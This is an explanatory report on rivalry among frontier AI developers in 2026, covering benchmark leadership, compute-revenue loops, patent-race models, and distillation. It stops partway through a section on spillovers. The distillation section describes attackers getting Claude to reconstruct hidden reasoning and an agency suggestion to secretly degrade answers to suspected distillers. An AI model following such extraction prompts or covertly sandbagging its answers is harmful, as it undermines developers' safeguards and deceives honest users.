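# Competition among frontier AI developers: whether a well-funded lab can stay ahead, and what rivalry does to safety

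## Who the frontier developers are and what it means to lead

A frontier AI developer, or frontier lab, is a company or research group whose best models are among the most capable yet built. The models are large neural networks that read and write text and computer code, and the public knows them mostly through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each leading lab says it is trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. This is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though labs define it differently. The labs compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors, and new models now come out every few weeks.

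### The developers in December 2026

Three labs are ahead of the rest: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their order changes quickly. In early September, Google had gone so long without a new large model that Meta's latest passed all of Google's on a closely watched index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Eight weeks later, Google was first on a newer edition of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks after that, Google's best model was third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

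Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. Both companies' models can beat a leader's at particular kinds of work. On the day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place overall, Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 both scored higher than it on a test of office work. But Pejic (2026) writes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that neither company's models have much clout in the market. Amazon trains its own models but, like Microsoft, relies heavily on other companies'. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer.

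The main Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen), specialise in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. How far they trail depends on the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put their best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leading model on its index. The gap had previously been 3 points. New tests may account for part of that jump. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index so that 60% of it uses private test sets or held-out answers, and the research institute Epoch AI cites some evidence in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than others do. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the open-weight lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity tests.

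Universities and small start-ups differ from these companies mainly in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity for training, testing and running models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and no university has a research budget near that. A university group can invent a training method, test other people's models or study the internals of an open-weight one, but it cannot train a competitor to Claude. Younger companies tend to look for a niche. Thinking Machines, for example, released a compact open model in November that scored 20 on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026). That was a strong result for its size, but Anthropic's best model scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

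### How labs make a frontier model

The work starts with experiments in which researchers train many small models to compare network designs, mixtures of training data and settings. They try to work out which improvements will still help in a far larger model. This takes a lot of compute, and it also takes people with judgment, because most ideas fail and trying them all at full size would cost too much.

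The next step is the large training run, called pretraining. Many chips work in parallel for weeks or months to train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that this simple process produces. Engineers track progress by the model's *loss* on text it has not seen, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each piece that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.) Pretraining requires bulk data and know-how that rarely appears in papers, such as which documents to throw out, how to divide one computation among so many chips, and what to do when a run goes wrong weeks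 after it started.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, graders (which can be people, programs or other models) score the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answer that scored better more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn at this stage. The data here are tasks that someone can mark reliably, and good ones are expensive. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised suppliers to get 206 such tasks for a benchmark called GDPx (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

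The lab then tests how capable the model is and whether it has dangerous abilities. Its own staff may use the model for some time before anyone outside does. A lab can also release a model in steps, as Google did when it opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users before the general public. Running a model takes compute, as training does, so every lab has to divide its chips among experiments, training runs and paying customers. That division affects how fast a lab can move, and it is one of three things that Anthropic now measures for the public in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

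### Four meanings of "leading"

Parekh, writing in *AI* on 26 November 2026, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic called it one between Anthropic and Google. Parekh compared model scores, revenue and valuations, while Pejic considered who can raise capital and reach customers. A lab can lead by having the best released model, the best unreleased model, the most important research ideas or the largest revenue, and one lab need not have all four.

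Released models are the easiest to compare because outsiders can test them, but which model leads depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many more benchmarks. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results, using models tested on several benchmarks to infer how hard each benchmark is. It sets the scale so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150 respectively. GDPx covers specialist work such as chip design, law and biology, and is much harder. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) used Arena to show that the "three-lab race" had two leaders at once.

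| Measure | First | Second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, November 2026 | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, 62 | Artificial Analysis |
| ECI, November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied at about 174 | | Parekh |
| GDPx, November 2026 | OpenAI, 19.3% | Anthropic, 16.4% | Kan and colleagues |
| Arena, October 2026 | Google | | Benaich |

Different developers also lead on different skills. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall but first at agentic scientific research, 3D design and robotics. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, with the previous generation of models, OpenAI led the ECI overall and in mathematics while Anthropic led in software engineering. Some of a lead in scores can come from spending more compute on each question. At its highest setting,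 Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, while Gemini 4 Neon, four points behind, costs $6.44. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, so ranking first does not mean that a model is AGI.

Pachocki's chart of OpenAI's loss also includes an unreleased internal model. Parekh reads its loss off the chart as about 0.73, against 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the released models and found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. The difference of 0.03 is therefore about ten weeks of progress at the recent pace, though it would have been well over a year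 at the old one. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve. The two curves cannot show whose internal model is stronger, because each lab measures loss on its own text.

Leadership in ideas is harder still to observe. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's frontier models, in 2017, and OpenAI turned it into the first hugely popular chatbot. Labs now guard their ideas more closely, so outsiders usually learn who had an important one some time after it mattered. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove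 confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated before publishing its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in revenue, with $17 billion against $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pejic. Google's AI revenue is hard to compare with theirs because it sells much of its AI as part of its office software and cloud services. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, according to Epoch AI, so a developer whose models are only months behind can be much further behind in revenue.

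### Why labs want to be first

The most obvious reason to lead is money. Customers with hard problems pay for the best model, and that income and the investors it attracts fund the chips that train the next one. Pejic, a commentator, writes that cash in frontier AI often translates linearly into model quality, though this is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. Leading also helps with hiring, because the strongest models and the most compute let researchers try things they cannot try elsewhere.

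Another reason to lead is influence over the rules. In November Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and commit not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Within two weeks Kaplan described the drawbacks of using pretraining loss and offered his own proposal. Governments and other labs have reason to listen to both men because their companies build the strongest models.

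The most valuable lead would be a permanent one. Anthropic writes that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. If that goes far enough, the lab with the best model might improve it faster than its rivals could improve theirs, and they might never catch up.

### What counts as safety work

Safety work begins with testing. Staff or outside evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it ever works against its instructions. Most of the large labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what safeguards they require before proceeding.

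Safeguards limit harm from a model in use. They include classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and the monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Alignment research studies how to train a model so that it actually pursues what its developers intend, and how to tell when it does not. Security protects the model's parameters and the lab's secrets from theft.

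Some of this work also helps the business. Good security protects a commercial lead, and customers want models that follow instructions. But safeguards can also put a model at a disadvantage, and GDPx offers a small example. Kan and colleagues write that safety classifiers lowered the overall scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more often.

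### The two questions

Can a well-funded lab stay ahead of its rivals in AI research? And does the rivalry lead labs to hurry and take less care with safety?

Some people think a rich lab can keep and even widen its lead, because money buys compute and researchers, better models bring in more money, and AI that does AI research will multiply the advantage. Others expect any lead to disappear within months, because researchers change employers, products and papers reveal methods, and copying a success costs less than achieving it first. On safety, many believe competition makes labs cut corners, since a lab that stops to check its model loses time to rivals that don't. Others think competition, or a careful lab in front, can make AI safer, because customers punish unreliable products and a leader with time to spare can be careful and set a standard for the rest.

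## The view that a rich lab can keep and widen its lead

People who expect a rich lab to stay in front usually describe a loop. The lab spends money on compute, uses it to run experiments and train larger models, attracts customers with the better models that result, and spends the revenue on more compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes this loop and adds that "the cycle compounds" (Friar, 2026).

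### The loop, step by step

Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and writes that a lab must commit to it years ahead. This favours labs that raise money early, because a data centre needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity as well as chips. A rival that raises the same sum two years later cannot get the same capacity right away.

Most of the compute then goes to research. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. The figures come from its S-1, the prospectus that a US company files before selling shares to the public, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A lab with less compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*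 points out. (How much of a model's quality comes from compute rather than ideas is a separate dispute.)

Better models bring in revenue that a lab can spend on research. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Hetzscholdt's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, and the company spent $9.7 billion, or about 60% of that, on research. A lab with a tenth of that revenue would need investors to cover most of the same research spending.

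Customers also bring information. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists real-world feedback and a clearer view of demand, which helps a lab decide how much compute to order. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, writes that signals from usage help OpenAI improve the whole system. This information is probably the weakest part of the loop. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast for the end of the year, ranked Anthropic's models first among five labs and its access to data last, which FutureSearch took as fairly strong evidence that data matter less than people think. Talent is also part of the loop, since a rich lab can pay researchers more.

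Friar supports the loop with three years of figures. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year. But these are three data points from one company during a boom, and serving customers itself takes compute. The figures are good evidence that a shortage of compute held back sales, but much weaker evidence that the sales helped OpenAI build a better model than its rivals had.

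The argument also has a gap, because every lab has a loop like this, and the lead widens only if the leader's loop runs faster than the follower's. If two labs both triple their compute every year, and one starts with three times as much, it stays exactly a year ahead in compute for as long as both keep that pace. At that growth rate, a lab with half the leader's compute is less than eight months behind.

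Proponents give three reasons why a rich lab will keep and widen its lead. The best model may sell for far more than the second best. Rivals can't use the chips and electricity that the leader has reserved. AI that does AI research might also multiply what a lab can do with its compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this last possibility as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

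### What its holders forecast

In early 2023 Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." TechCrunch obtained the deck that April, and AIwire (2023) reported that Anthropic was then trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. According to a longer excerpt of TechCrunch's article in a Future Timeline forum post, *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, Anthropic planned a model that would take about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, several orders of magnitude more than it thought the biggest models of the day had needed. The day after the article appeared, VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh* linked the plan, which included raising up to $5 billion in two years, to a wider worry that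 a handful of companies would come to control AI.

The forecast has been more accurate about newcomers than about established rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all training large models in April 2023, and they are the three in front now. But the lead moved among them several times this autumn, so none is too far ahead for the other two to catch. The "subsequent cycles" have also barely begun. The deck's price estimate was clearly too low. Anthropic has raised $141 billion so far, according to Mowshowitz, about 28 times the sum in the plan.

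In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument about money. He expected revenue from each generation of models to lead companies to pay for a much larger one. He projected that the biggest training cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and more than $1 trillion by about 2030. Few companies could afford that, and in a footnote he suggested that "a consolidation to just a few leading labs" might put a growing share of the world's chips into the largest cluster. He allowed that several companies might have giant clusters, and did not forecast a single winner.

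Revenue has grown a lot since then, but more slowly than he expected. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might be selling AI at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a check of his forecasts carried out largely by Claude in March, put the best figure at $60 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to $67 billion a year.

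None of these people is neutral. Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money, and Aschenbrenner now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay (Fortune, 2026). Their numbers can be checked, and their interests are a reason to check them rather than to ignore the argument.

### When a follower gives up

A lead is much safer if rivals stop trying to close it. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out when a firm that is behind would quit a race in which the first firm to make an invention takes most of the reward.

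In the simplest model by Fudenberg and colleagues, two firms do research at the same fixed cost. A firm's chance of making the discovery in the next moment rises with its experience, meaning how long it has been at work. While the race lasts, the firm makes an average of μV − c a year, where V is the value of the patent, c is the yearly cost of research and μ is the yearly rate of discovery at the firm's present level of experience. This average is negative at first and turns positive once the firm has enough experience. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that the patent is worth enough to repay one firm's research but too little to repay two firms that both carry on to the end.

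Under these conditions a head start of a single day is enough to drive the second firm out. If both firms carry on, the leader will be the first to reach the point where it can expect a profit even against a competitor. From then on it will never quit, so the second firm, which still expects a loss, will have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the second quits at the start to save its money. It does so even though it might have made the discovery first by luck, because it can never overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

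The result changes if the follower can jump ahead. Suppose the research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a finished design. A follower may get the preliminary invention first by luck, and the old leader may then have to quit. So both firms may find it worth competing, at least for a while.

Secrecy can also keep a race open. In another of the models, firms climb a ladder with a known number of steps. In each period a firm can climb one step, or sprint up two at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's move only after the period ends. A firm two or more steps behind quits. A firm one step behind may quit or sprint, so the leader must sometimes sprint in case it does. If the firms are level and near the top, both sprint. The sooner each firm sees the other's progress, the smaller the gap a follower can hope to close, and with no delay any lead is decisive again.

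Frontier AI looks more like the open races. Labs keep their best ideas and some of their models to themselves, and a new training method can change which lab leads. The market also seems to have room for more than one company, since Anthropic and OpenAI each took in at least $10 billion last quarter. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI firms as earning profits continuously rather than competing for a single prize. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

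### An example with two labs

A hypothetical example shows how much a setback matters. Suppose each $1 billion of research buys a one-in-fifty chance of a breakthrough, so a breakthrough costs $50 billion on average. The larger lab spends $10 billion a year and the smaller one $5 billion. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and neither lab pays interest.

If each lab needs one more breakthrough, the smaller lab has a one-in-three chance of winning. It should stay in the race as long as the prize is worth more than $50 billion, because each billion it spends brings in, on average, a fiftieth of the prize. The larger lab's budget doesn't affect this decision. A richer rival wins more often but ends the race sooner, so the smaller lab spends less before it loses.

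Suppose the smaller lab needs two breakthroughs and the larger lab needs one. The next breakthrough would only bring the smaller lab level, so it should carry on only if being level is worth more than $50 billion. From a level position it wins a third of the time and spends about $17 billion on average before either lab finishes. If the prize is V billion dollars, it should continue only if V/3 − 17 > 50, which means the prize must exceed about $200 billion. If the larger lab is the one behind, it wins two-thirds of the time after drawing level and spends about $33 billion on average. It should continue only if 2V/3 − 33 > 50, which requires a prize above about $125 billion.

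| Position of the lab that is deciding | Smaller lab stays in if the prize exceeds | Larger lab stays in if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Level, one breakthrough to go | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| One breakthrough behind | $200 billion | $125 billion |
| One breakthrough behind, larger lab spending $50 billion a year | $600 billion | $105 billion |

With a prize of $150 billion, the richer lab survives a piece of bad luck that would make the poorer one quit, and this advantage grows with the difference in budgets. Luck also gives the poorer lab a reason to compete. If exactly $50 billion of research always produced a breakthrough, the poorer lab would be certain to lose from a level start and should quit however large the prize was.

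The size of the prize weakens this view, though. Someone who thinks AGI is worth trillions of dollars should expect a lab to stay in the race even when it is one breakthrough behind a rival ten times as rich. In Fudenberg and colleagues' ladder model, a larger reward similarly keeps the follower in the race longer and makes overtaking more likely. The follower still has to find the money to continue.

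### Whether the leader tries harder

The argument so far assumes that the labs' budgets are fixed, but a lab can choose how much to spend. Economists call it "increasing dominance" when the leader in a race tries harder than the follower and so widens the gap. Suppose a company with the market to itself earns 100 a year, and two competing companies earn 30 each. If the follower catches up, the leader loses 70 and the follower gains only 30, so the leader will pay more to prevent this than the follower will pay to achieve it. The follower then has less chance of catching up and may cut its spending, which makes the leader's position safer still. Fudenberg and Koh group the 1983 paper with work by the economists Harris and Vickers on "the discouragement of laggards."

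Kenneth Arrow had pointed out an opposing effect in 1962. If a company earns 60 a year from an old product and would earn 100 from a new one that replaces it, it gains only 40 by inventing the new product, while a newcomer would gain the full 100. This replacement effect gives the newcomer more reason to hurry.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on how close the rivals are. If a rival is about to release the new product, the leader will lose its old income anyway, so it might as well replace its old product itself. If no rival is close, the leader can keep selling what it has. Three labs are now releasing strong models within weeks of each other, so the replacement effect is probably weak among them. It may matter more to a company with a large older business that AI threatens, such as Google with its search engine.

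### Money, returns and customers

Rivals have found the money so far, and the loop has not always favoured whoever was ahead. In 2024 OpenAI was selling at a rate of $6 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue for the whole year was $386 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue. It did so with most of its investors' money unspent, since it still has $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz. Other labs can raise a great deal too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow next year. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses.

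Smaller developers are in a much worse position. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Spending may therefore determine which companies can compete at the frontier, but not which of them wins. FutureSearch noted that Meta's heavy spending had not paid off with its Llama 4 models. It predicted that Anthropic would be in the lead at the end of 2026, despite ranking it last of the five labs on compute, because it gave more weight to talent and to the use of AI in research. In November, Anthropic was first on Artificial Analysis' index.

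In late 2024, it looked doubtful that more spending would keep producing much better models. Anonymous OpenAI employees said that Orion, the company's next large model, was too similar to earlier ones after training on synthetic data (text written by other models). *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* describes AI leaders as divided, with one insisting that progress was not levelling off. The optimists have been right so far, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster this year than before. But better methods may explain much of that, and a rival that discovers them can get the same gain without matching the leader's budget.

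Customers are harder to keep. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', though some people attribute it to seasonal effects.

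Anthropic's costs are much less flexible. It has committed to spending at least $475 billion on future cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips, and owes much of this no matter how little its customers use. If it fell behind, it could lose sales while its bills stayed the same, leaving less money for the research it needed to recover. It has been offering businesses discounts for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, roughly 2% of its cloud commitments.

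## The view that leads in AI research soon leak away

People who expect any lead to disappear within months point out that much of the cost of research comes from finding out what works, so a rival that learns the results can skip part of that work. Economists call it a spillover when one company produces knowledge and others use it without paying its full cost.

### The "no moat" memo

In April 2023, a Google engineer posted an internal memo that argued almost the opposite of Anthropic's pitch deck, which became public the same month. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is whatever protects a business from its competitors.

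Sernau thought Google should worry less about OpenAI than about the hobbyists and academics working on open models. Someone had leaked the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model in early March, and outsiders were improving it within days. They used LoRA, a technique that makes retraining very cheap by storing the changes to a model in compressed form. A group from several universities trained the chatbot Vicuna for $300, partly on ChatGPT conversations users had posted online. Berkeley's Koala cost $100, and in more than half of comparisons people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that giant models were slowing it down, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

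Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it, and its commercial predictions have been poor. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion last quarter, and the best open-weight model is well behind theirs on Artificial Analysis' index. Sernau's point about secrecy has held up better. He argued that Google had to assume its rivals knew everything it knew, because its researchers were regularly leaving for other companies.

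People who hold this view in 2026 mostly make the smaller claim that a competent follower can stay close behind. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in a blind test preferred it to every leading US model for building the visible parts of websites. On Moonshot's own benchmarks it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and lost to Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

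### Papers, people and proof that it can be done

A follower can learn a lot from a partial description. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Seven months later, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team worked without DeepMind's full paper, which came out the same day as RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the compute.

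Other secrets leave with employees. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told US senators that an important training secret may fit in a few sentences, and that researchers often take such secrets to a new employer in their heads (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Secrets can also be stolen. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and extracted information about how the company builds its models, and this spring hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs.

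Sometimes knowing that an advance is possible is enough for rival labs to reproduce it, which Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Within months, several other labs had their own. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

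DeepSeek-R1 was the most famous of these followers. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. The comparison leaves out experiments and failed runs, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's research cost a tenth as much.

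Anyone can use an open-weight model, including developers in the leader's own country. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, began fine-tuning its Inkling model on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers can keep doing this only while strong labs choose to release weights, and labs change their minds. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, while Baidu gave up on closed models for a time after seeing DeepSeek's success.

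### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 70%, "dog" 25% and "car" almost nothing. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student learns to match all these probabilities. It learns that "dog" was a good guess and "car" a bad one, which it could not have learned from the word "cat" alone. Labs routinely distill their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way.

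A rival usually cannot train the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, because a commercial service doesn't return them with its text. Instead, the rival sends the teacher a very large number of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains the student to predict them token by token. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful, but labs tend to hide the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a way round this, in which attackers gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the steps behind it. A rival can also have the teacher grade the student's answers or write tasks for reinforcement learning.

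DeepSeek's experiments show how much ability can pass from one model to another. The company used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

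| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. Epoch AI finds that the compute savings were also uneven, at severalfold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. It suspects that such figures depend as much on the benchmark as on the method. It tentatively estimates that distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further across a broad range of abilities.

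### The accusations, and how much distillation explains

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

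In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimates how much data these exchanges provided. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives MiniMax and Moonshot a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, so that much data could have noticeably improved the two labs' models. He considers the share taken by DeepSeek, the lab most Americans have heard of, negligible.

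The accusations have grown since then. In June Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai and the original three labs in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' claim that distillation is central to how these companies build models. The agencies also dispute the often-quoted $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek's model, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

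A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Some American companies have also defended distillation. Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction. All of these parties have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from restrictions on cheap rivals, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that train or run models.

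It is fairly well established that the labs used distillation. Toner, who does not sell models, calls the evidence strong. However, she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, because it can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) also argues that people have overstated distillation's effect.

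The best technical reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability, and in this stage the student has to make its own attempts and learn from its mistakes. Another model's attempts can't replace them, and producing them takes most of the stage's compute. Distilled data can give the student a good start, especially in a field that is new to it, but the lab still needs the chips and the engineering to continue. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, concludes that the technique is becoming less important. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect.

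ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. Its founder reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*), so at least one well-informed company thought distillation would speed up its work. A comparison of the same large model trained with and without distilled data would settle the matter, but nobody has published one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures so far don't measure how much distillation contributed.

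Distillation would be difficult to stop. Labs can close suspicious accounts and share information about them, but Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that a rival can also buy other people's conversations with the model. The three US agencies suggest secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers, which would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake. Even a complete cut-off might not change much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs that lack the data of a company such as ByteDance.

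### Whether the follower gains more than the leader

A leaked method narrows the gap between two labs only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI considers a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute. If a new method doubles what both labs get from their chips, the smaller lab is still a factor of ten behind.

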